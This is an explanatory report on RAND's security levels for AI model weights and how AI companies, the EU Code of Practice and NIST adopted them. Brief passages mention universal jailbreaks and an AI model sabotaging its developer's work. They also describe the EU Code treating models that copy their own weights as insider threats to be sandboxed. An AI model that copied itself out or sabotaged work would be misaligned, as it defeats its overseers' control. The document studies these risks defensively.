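Model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers, is harder to judge. Nevo cited work by researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI who recovered one layer of OpenAI models through the service OpenAI sells to the public. He knew of no case in which anyone had extracted a whole frontier model this way. The experts' views on the difficulty of extraction ranged from trivial to mathematically impossible. Nevo thought the best argument against its feasibility was that nobody can recover 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers.

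He was still wary of ruling it out, because a thief may need only part of the model and popular services produce a great many answers. He also pointed to an older attack on mobile phones, in which researchers first needed tens of thousands of queries to recover the secret key on a SIM card, but needed only eight after a few more years of work.

Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of answers a day, or about 12.5 gigabytes. A service of that size would use up a 2-terabyte model's yearly 5 per cent allowance in eight days. Its owner would have to spread the work over dozens of separately protected copies or loosen the limit.

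That may be why the experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both could be right about different systems. A tight limit is far more practical on a research server with a few dozen users than on a chatbot with 100 million.

### SL5: isolation from the outside world

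RAND words its highest level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states (OC5).

For training and some research, RAND proposes a completely isolated network. Data leaves rarely, on encrypted media that hold only a small fraction of the weights, and several people inspect and approve each transfer. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month, or 600 gigabytes a year. That is six times what the suggested SL4 limit would allow for a 2-terabyte model, so the protection depends heavily on the people inspecting the transfers.

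A model that serves customers can't be completely cut off from them. For this use, RAND proposed a device based on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that protects cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but it would have no way to output the weights, even for the company that owns them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it did not resolve how the units would exchange data quickly enough to run a large model.

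At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running. If a production system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it. If they lose an encryption key, the data can't be recovered. Nobody works on the system alone, armed guards protect the site, and inspectors check the equipment about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material receive personal protection, because a state might threaten them.

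RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It had left out measures that needed new research or might prove infeasible, so the remaining obstacles were mainly in engineering and organisation. Even so, RAND expected some of the work to take years.

Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) describes several major organisational obstacles to reaching SL5, drawing on her work as co-leader of a cross-industry task force on that level. AI companies employ many foreign engineers whom they can't easily replace, and US security clearances take too long for the industry. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Thiergart also listed as an open question whether a company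 could keep offering its models to users while meeting SL5.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by IFP, later proposed a national effort to reach that level. By May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues had written a first draft standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

RAND was more hopeful that August. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies or governments can build SL5 facilities for running trained models "today using proven technologies". The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. It also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND says these constraints limit the centres' general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proposal only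 narrows the 2024 judgement, because it doesn't cover training or everyday research, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps.

### Borrowed government yardsticks

RAND tied the levels to US government schemes that security specialists already knew. One, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes four stages of progress towards "zero trust", the principle that a network should check every user and device each time, even those already inside. RAND matched these stages to SL1 through SL4.

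| Level | Yardstick | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 to SL4 | CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model | Four stages: Traditional (SL1), Initial (SL2), Advanced (SL3) and Optimal (SL4) |
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 | Rules for contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems |
| SL3 | CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | The Pentagon's top tier of requirements for protecting such information from persistent, skilled attackers; unfinished when RAND wrote |
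| SL4 | FedRAMP High | The strictest general set of controls in the US government's programme for approving cloud services |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information | The safeguards for some of the most secret US intelligence, which staff handle in specially built rooms |

RAND wanted companies to adopt equivalent measures but did not require certification. A certificate wouldn't prove that a company had reached the level, because the government wrote these rules mainly to protect its own information and each is only one item in a long benchmark. For example, a company could meet all the FedRAMP High controls and still fall short of SL3 by letting hundreds of researchers read its weights.

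### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, such as whether to make the benchmark slightly stricter or looser, or to add or remove a few measures. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more basic. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, including the strongest states, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

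Companies that go beyond SL3 will slow their research for very little benefit if the optimists are right, but if the pessimists are right, a company could spend years on SL5 and still have its model stolen. RAND could not test which view was right, because nobody had built an SL5 system and states keep their best operations secret. Its upper benchmarks are a compromise between these very different views, so companies should have less confidence in them than in the lower ones.

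At SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. They also found it easier to agree on what belonged in each benchmark than on which measures would improve security the most. This makes it harder for a company that can't implement everything at once to decide what to do first. The experts did agree that companies need sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see what is happening on its network and respond.

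RAND was openly unsure about defences specific to AI, such as adding hidden text before a user's request or slightly altering the model's output. It included several of these but called them less reliable than most of the other measures.

### How RAND meant companies to use the benchmarks

RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It intended them to inform a security team's decisions, and Nevo told the interviewer that companies need measures comparable to those listed, not identical to them. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five definitions unchanged but renamed the levels "weight SLs" to distinguish them from their own levels for research ideas. They also warned that their benchmarks are not a complete standard.

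A company that says "we are at SL3" may therefore mean either that it has put the SL3 measures in place or that its defences would stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled researcher. A company might stop those attackers with different measures from RAND's, or adopt every measure on RAND's list and still fail to stop them. RAND admitted that judging which real systems meet the requirements is "a challenging and even controversial task", and did not set up a procedure for it.

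*Securing AI Model Weights* advised that a company should generally bring one level to maturity before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. A company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest, such as redesigning its data centres.

RAND left open which models need which level. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo has since said that even a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

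## How AI companies wrote the levels into their safety frameworks (2024 to 2026)

RAND did not decide which models need which level, so AI companies have mostly decided this themselves in their safety frameworks. These frameworks are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic was the first to draw on RAND's work, before RAND had published the study.

### Anthropic: from measures to attackers

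Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 graded safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL numbers do not correspond to RAND's. At ASL-3, the company promised to harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. The policy summarised the measures by theme, such as storing sensitive weights centrally and letting staff use them only through managed interfaces. Anthropic based this summary on the RAND study, which was published eight months later, and said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures once the study was out.

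The study came out in May 2024, but the promised list did not follow. In October, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed most of the detail about security measures. It wanted to specify what its security should achieve while staying free to change the methods as it learned more, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

The new ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, and it listed the attackers this covered. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the same list: politically motivated hackers, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups that have the resources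 of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days.

The outsiders on the list fall roughly within RAND's OC1 to OC3, and most of the excluded attackers belong in OC4 or OC5. ASL-3 is therefore close to SL3 in its protection against outsiders.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not add much to their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. This reasoning does not cover a state that steals the weights and then loses control of them.

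The policy still mentioned RAND, but less prominently. Version 2.2 listed *Securing AI Model Weights* under "existing guidance", beside advice from government agencies and several general security standards. Anthropic promised to align with this guidance "where appropriate". Anthropic also expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees for security and related work, which is similar to RAND's minimum of 5 per cent for SL3.

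More of RAND's detail appears outside the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic also published 17 security controls that it planned for ASL-3, which it described as non-binding. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on the web page where it tracks changes to the policy. Several resemble RAND's SL3 measures, including research tools that give no direct access to the weights and a rule that a colleague must approve temporary access. The company also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders.

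Anthropic said it would delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it, even with temporary measures. It also said it would pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security promise by changing a footnote. The October 2024 text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Among insiders, ASL-3 then covered only employees who could not get into those systems at all.

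Anthropic calls this a "minor revision", but it removed the senior researcher RAND had in mind for OC3 from the attackers ASL-3 covers. A company could then meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic's explanation in the changelog was that the weapons danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards generally, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For models that can do AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which generally requires no theft.

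The argument about employees holds only if a thief keeps the model private. Anthropic can repair a jailbreak, but not a leak like LLaMA's.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger security for more capable models. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from "state-level adversaries", and Anthropic expected that such a model might need even stronger security. Anthropic had not worked out what ASL-4 involved, but it called the safeguards in its policy "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

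### Anthropic's retreat from SL4

Nine months later, Anthropic withdrew the promise to protect its weights from states. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy names a RAND level only in its recommendations for the industry.

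Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help skilled teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. To address the weapons danger, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. Its plan for automated research includes unconventional projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, which it says it had launched by April 2026. It also wants to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats.

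Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division. Anthropic now counts research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also count if it plausibly came from automation. The threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown that had other causes, however much work the AI was doing. Anthropic promises not to weaken its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer lists the attackers they should stop.

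The security level Anthropic recommends can change, because the company would set it by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible international or industry safety regime. Members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the leading cyber powers all joined, the recommendation could fall below SL4.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

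RAND's findings supported another argument, that Anthropic could not honestly promise on its own to keep out the most capable states. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. Karnofsky wrote that standards as high as SL5 aren't currently possible. RAND, which had thanked him for his help with its study, had made the same judgement in 2024.

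RAND's judgement supports only part of the change, because it was about SL5, whereas Anthropic turned SL4 into a recommendation. RAND expected SL4 to be expensive and disruptive but did not call it impossible. The judgement was also a year old when Anthropic described its safeguards as achievable. It is a good reason not to promise the level above ASL-4, but the decision about SL4 has to be justified by cost and competition.

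Critics say Anthropic dropped a commitment when it became hard to keep, and Williams and Freund take this criticism seriously. Anthropic's policy had implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, and releasing the model anyway would have damaged its reputation. A pause would also have shown governments that the company considered the danger real. Releasing a model after publishing a report that admits to a high risk is unlikely to have the same effect. Some people also complained that Anthropic had let the old promise look firmer than it was. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too.

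The reply is that no company can solve the problem alone, and that the promise was always conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version went further and allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

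Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow, and they welcome the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. They point out that the change did not lower any existing protection. But Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started with strong ones that it could lower if competitors lagged.

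They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They argue that if the obstacle really is that companies must act together, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

The argument from competition is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can choose the least protected one and SL4 at a single company achieves little. The argument is weaker when one company is well ahead, because no other company has an equivalent model to steal. Anthropic accepts this, and promises that if it has clear evidence that it leads with a model able to automate research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. But it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in that position.

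### Google DeepMind: numbered levels with alternatives

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly than any other leading developer. It published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The second version, published in February 2025, recommended a security level for each dangerous capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, says that its level N is "generally aligned" with RAND's SL N.

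Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the benchmarks. RAND meant companies to use the levels this way, but the company must then choose the measures itself, and it describes them briefly. Level 3 "may include" measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone and make it harder to take data out. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security.

Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that could help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, but argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it because they lack the abilities of RAND's OC3 groups.

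Anthropic came to a different conclusion about a similar danger in its 2025 policy, because it counted organised cybercrime groups among the thieves to stop. A more capable thief might publish the weights, which weakens both Google DeepMind's argument and Anthropic's argument about insiders.

Google DeepMind also recommends level 2+ for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. It expects well-resourced states to be interested in models that can assist cyberattacks, but thinks automated defences could limit the harm and that higher security would hold back innovation too much. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly, giving society time to respond.

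Earlier versions recommended plain SL2 for all three dangers. The "plus" adds measures such as a dedicated insider risk team, background checks, and tests that imitate well-resourced attackers. RAND placed its insider threat programme at SL3, so level 2+ includes some of what belongs to SL3. Google DeepMind aims these additions at insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", which nearly describes OC3, but it does not claim level 2+ would stop an OC3 operation. The new level could be almost anywhere in the wide gap between SL2 and SL3.

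Google DeepMind recommends higher levels for models that can speed up or automate AI research. A model should have level 3 if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It should have level 4 if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, because a thief with enough computing power might quickly use it to build something far more dangerous. The company adds that the whole field must adopt level 4 at this threshold.

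None of these levels is a firm requirement. Google DeepMind can proceed with a model that lacks the recommended security if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. The company could therefore satisfy its policy without reaching the recommended level if its competitors were equally lax. It can also proceed if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

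*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, welcomes level 2+ as a higher standard, particularly for its attention to insiders, but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement. The framework's governance section does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### OpenAI: required practices and no named attacker

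The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, classifies dangerous capabilities as High if they significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and as Critical if they create a new kind of threat. Its security section refers to general standards, including FedRAMP and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It does not mention RAND or specify which attackers the company should be able to stop.

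For models with High capability, OpenAI requires practices that include several layers of defence, strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call at all hours. Many of these also appear in RAND's benchmarks, from SL2 upwards. But OpenAI gives little detail about how thoroughly it must carry out each practice. "Strictly limited" access could mean 20 people or 500, whereas RAND's benchmarks for SL3 cap the number of people with access.

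OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without them, but it set tighter conditions than Google DeepMind did. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

For Critical models, the framework required safeguards during development as well as before release, but left the details for later. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that a forthcoming model called Astra might already have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that the framework still needed updating. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model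 had crossed the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

By then, OpenAI had tightened security in practice. It required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and it designed its networks so that one compromised component could not by itself open a path to the internet. A significant number of Astra projects were still paused in August because they did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI called these safeguards the strictest on any of its projects, but outsiders cannot tell from that which grade of attacker they would stop.

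In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood that December. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on protecting weights in every framework except the one from Naver, a South Korean company. The companies' commitments differ greatly.

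Microsoft's framework comes closest to RAND's definition of SL3. For models it rates as high-risk, Microsoft promises measures that protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", without limiting which insiders this covers. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, much as RAND proposed for SL4. Microsoft admits that security practices need further work before they can protect such models.

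Elon Musk's company xAI says its security can already stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Its framework also includes measures against distillation, which many other frameworks ignore. Anthropic dropped its commitment against distillation at ASL-2 in October 2024 because it judged that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to require it.

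Meta scales its protection with the risk, but promises to prevent hacking of critical-risk models only as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Amazon describes its existing defences in unusual detail, including the type of encryption, but doesn't say which attackers they should keep out. NVIDIA promises to restrict access to essential staff and follow "rigorous security protocols". Cohere, a Canadian developer, lists ordinary corporate controls.

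At two smaller developers, a citation of RAND or a level number is a poor guide to how much security the company promises. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, says it will base its security measures on RAND's study once its models become proficient at dangerous tasks. It describes those measures only in a few general phrases, and promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels of its own, and its level 2 promises much more than RAND's SL2. It should make theft highly unlikely even for state-sponsored organisations, which RAND does not expect of a system below SL4.

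The table compares the provisions. For the companies from Microsoft down, it follows the clauses that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company and version | RAND named? | Level or attacker | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | No | Existing ASL-3 protections or better | Help for people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Company's own plan |
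| | Yes | Roughly SL4 | Ability to replace scarce weapons experts; automated AI research | Recommended to the industry |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Level 2+ | Severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Recommended |
| | Yes | Level 3 | Substantially faster AI progress | Recommended |
| | Yes | Level 4 | Full automation of AI research teams | Recommended to the whole field |
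| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | No | List of practices, no attacker | High capability | Required |
| | No | Left for a later update | Critical capability | Required, but not specified |
| Microsoft | No | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | High risk | Promised |
| xAI | No | Motivated non-state actor | None | Described as already in place |
| Magic | Yes | Non-state attackers, "eventually" states | Proficiency at dangerous tasks | Promised |
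| G42 | No | Own levels, with state-sponsored thieves from level 2 | Rising capability | Promised |
| Meta | No | Hackers, no grade given | High or critical risk | Promised, with a limit of practicability at the top tier |
| Amazon | No | No attacker named | Critical capability | Promised |
| NVIDIA | No | No attacker named | Frontier capability before release | Promised |
| Cohere | No | General cyber risks and insiders | None | Current practice |
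| Naver | No | No provision on weights | None | None |

### What citing RAND changed

In the provisions in the table, companies recommend numbered RAND levels but do not unconditionally promise to reach them. They state their outright promises in their own terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but each makes its compliance depend partly on what the rest of the industry does.

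The shared scale still reveals some differences between companies. If a model doubled the speed of AI progress but couldn't yet replace a whole research team, Anthropic would recommend about SL4 and Google DeepMind would recommend SL3. Under RAND's definitions, the main difference is whether the weights should be safe from the ordinary operations of a leading intelligence agency. The same comparison isn't possible with OpenAI's list of practices.

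RAND's method of defining security by the attacker seems to have been more useful than the numbers it gave the levels. Microsoft and xAI each name a kind of attacker, so an outsider could in principle hire a team to imitate that attacker and test whether the defences hold. Google DeepMind's level 2+ is harder to test this way because the company, although it cites RAND, hasn't said whom the extra measures should stop. Magic's promise is vague, and citing RAND mostly lends it authority without making it more specific.

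Two commentators argued online about this trade-off when Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024. One complained that the new ASL-3 standard was vaguer because it replaced specific measures with general themes. The other agreed that the specific measures were gone, but thought the standard was now clearer about more important things. The 2023 text referred only to "non-state actors", while the new one listed which groups the standard covered and which it did not, and described how the company should check its defences.

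The critic came to agree with this view. Nobody yet knew which measures would work best, so a company that committed to a fixed list of them might waste its effort. The later footnote on insiders unexpectedly supports the second commentator, because Anthropic had named the attackers it aimed to defend against, and anyone could therefore see exactly which ones it had removed.

Both commentators thought a promise of this kind depends on auditing, which the frameworks provide for unevenly. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Outside review of its risk reports is required only in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". OpenAI promises regular third-party audits of its security controls, including how well they withstand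 the threats it has identified, but it does not publicly commit to having them tested against a particular level of attacker.

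## How governments and legislators used the levels (2024 to 2026)

A law can make the promises in companies' safety frameworks binding and let outsiders check them. The European Union (EU) came close to making SL3 the minimum for the most capable models, but then let companies choose which attackers to guard against. In the United States, a government draft on data centre security covers many of the threats RAND studied but does not grade attackers.

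### The EU's move away from SL3

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These companies must, among other things, adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A Code of Practice explains how they can meet these duties.

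Independent experts wrote the Code, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. Some of the drafters knew the safety debate well. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the working group on technical safeguards, including security. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

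The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used RAND's scale after commenters on the first draft asked for more concrete safeguards. It would have committed companies to protect their unreleased weights from well-resourced non-state groups and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged companies to aim for SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights. The drafters said they expected comments on the level they had chosen.

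The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed the requirement to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". RAND's goal is to stop a certain grade of attacker, while its benchmark is a list of measures. Under the new wording, a company could use different measures if they stopped the same attackers, which was closer to RAND's intention.

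The July 2025 final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) replaced SL3 with a "Security Goal" that each company defines for itself. The company must specify which attackers it intends to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code still cites RAND's study, but only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with.

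| Version | Attackers to stop | Role of RAND's work | Protection against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders | SL3 benchmark as the minimum | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects state thieves |
| Third draft | The same, with AI systems counted among the insiders | SL3 goal or equivalent as the minimum | SL4 and SL5 given as examples of higher goals |
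| Final Code | Chosen by the company, but including non-state outsiders and insiders | Example of relevant guidance | Needed if the company expects state attackers |

The final Code still requires companies to consider the kinds of attackers in RAND's OC3, but it doesn't specify how capable those attackers are. One company could therefore prepare for a crime syndicate and another for a lone hacker, since both are non-state outsiders.

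The Code limits this freedom by requiring companies to keep the risk from theft "acceptable". Companies write the criteria for this themselves, though they must justify them and include a safety margin. A regulator can challenge a weak goal but has no fixed minimum to compare it with.

Two drafts of the Code named RAND's levels, and the final version cites its study. This is better evidence of RAND's influence than their shared method of starting from the attacker, which older security standards for industrial systems also used.

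### The measures that remain in the Code

The Code also has an appendix of security measures. A company can replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce them in stages as its models become more capable. The table compares some of them with the nearest measures in RAND's benchmarks.

| Measure in the EU Code | Nearest measure in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|
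| Regular software updates | SL1: within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | SL2 |
| Background checks on people who might gain access to the weights | SL3: checks on every employee, with extensive screening every six months for those with access |
| Limits on how many people have less protected access to the weights | SL3: caps of 20, 50 or 100 people, depending on the kind of access |
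| Limits on output from systems that use the weights | SL3 for some uses, SL4 for every continuous connection out of the protected setup |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | SL4, when available |

The measures range from SL1 to SL4, but the Code leaves out most of RAND's numbers. For example, each company can set its own limit on access, as long as it explains how that limit meets the Security Goal it wrote for itself.

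The Code sets some exact requirements. Companies must encrypt weights with at least 256-bit encryption in storage and in transit, and recheck at least every six months who and what may access them. They must also keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which helps with RAND's concern about forgotten copies on badly protected servers.

The EU exempts companies from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. RAND had excluded only models that developers had released publicly. The EU also exempts models whose weights are secret, presumably because a thief could download a better model instead. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is worse than its public rivals at most tasks but better at, say, biology.

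Both drafts of the Code covered unreleased "algorithmic insights" as well as weights, but the appendix to the final Code has specific protections only for the weights. RAND later gave such insights their own security levels.

The Code's section on insider threats covers models that copy their own weights or sabotage the company's work, whereas RAND's attacker grades describe operations by people. Companies must run models in sandboxes (isolated environments such as virtual machines) and check training data for signs of tampering. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the Code treats self-copying as a security problem, but it does not specify how capable a model the sandbox should contain.

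### Why METR's template still mentions SL3

METR, the nonprofit that compared companies' safety frameworks, also wrote a template for companies that need a framework. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, requires at least RAND's SL3 goal, which can give the impression that the EU does too. METR based this version mainly on the third draft of the Code and noted that it did not represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

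The template shows how a company might have matched the levels to dangers under that draft. The company would need SL3 before developing a model that could carry out attacks like those of state hackers at a competitive cost, or guide non-experts through making chemical or biological weapons. It would need "SL4+" for a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress or cheaply replace entry-level researchers. In one of METR's scenarios, a leading state steals such a model and uses it to speed up its own AI research. METR cautioned that the security measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed".

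METR revised its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), after the EU published the final Code. The August version no longer lists SL3 as a general minimum in its summary, but keeps it for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own. METR explains that the Code does not prescribe the template's risk tiers or their safeguards, so the template is an example of how a company could use SL3, not evidence that EU law requires it. In the November version, METR adds that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

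### What signing the Code commits a company to

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act applies to them either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the Code for this, and the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter has to show in another way that it meets the duties that chapter covers.

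A signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal. It must also explain how far the measures align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's. The signatory can't remove sensitive details from the report unless national security law requires it to. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

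This gives the regulator information that the public rarely gets. An official could compare two companies' Security Goals even though neither uses a RAND number. But much of the evidence comes from the companies. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and for frequent simulated attacks "as appropriate". A company might therefore satisfy the regulator without any outsider testing whether its defences stop the attackers it named.

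From August 2025, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and offered to help them comply. The European Commission said it would enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

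The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can use such requests to question whether the attackers a company has chosen to defend against are strong enough.

The Code may also influence companies' practices outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety and security chapter could indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. If so, other countries may adopt the idea of a Security Goal without adopting SL3.

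### Data centre security in the United States

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of SP 800-239, an analysis to prepare for such guidance, and invited comments until 25 September 2026. NIST's guidelines are voluntary for private companies.

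Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, do not use RAND's levels or cite its study. They start from NIST's guidance for high-performance computing, the large systems that scientists use for simulations, and ask what is different about AI. They divide a data centre into four zones (computing, storage, outside access and management) and describe the threats and possible defences.

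NIST's list of threats is broader than RAND's. It includes model theft, poisoned training data, attacks that overload a service, and faulty chips that silently give wrong results. RAND had set aside tampering and availability to concentrate on keeping the weights secret. NIST has to consider them because a data centre must also produce correct results and keep running.

Many of the proposed defences resemble RAND's, including zero trust, confidential computing and human approval for critical actions. Guo and Tomlinson also suggest that some high-security data centres could limit the speed of incoming and outgoing data, but don't give a figure. These similarities are weak evidence of RAND's influence, because zero trust and confidential computing are established security methods.

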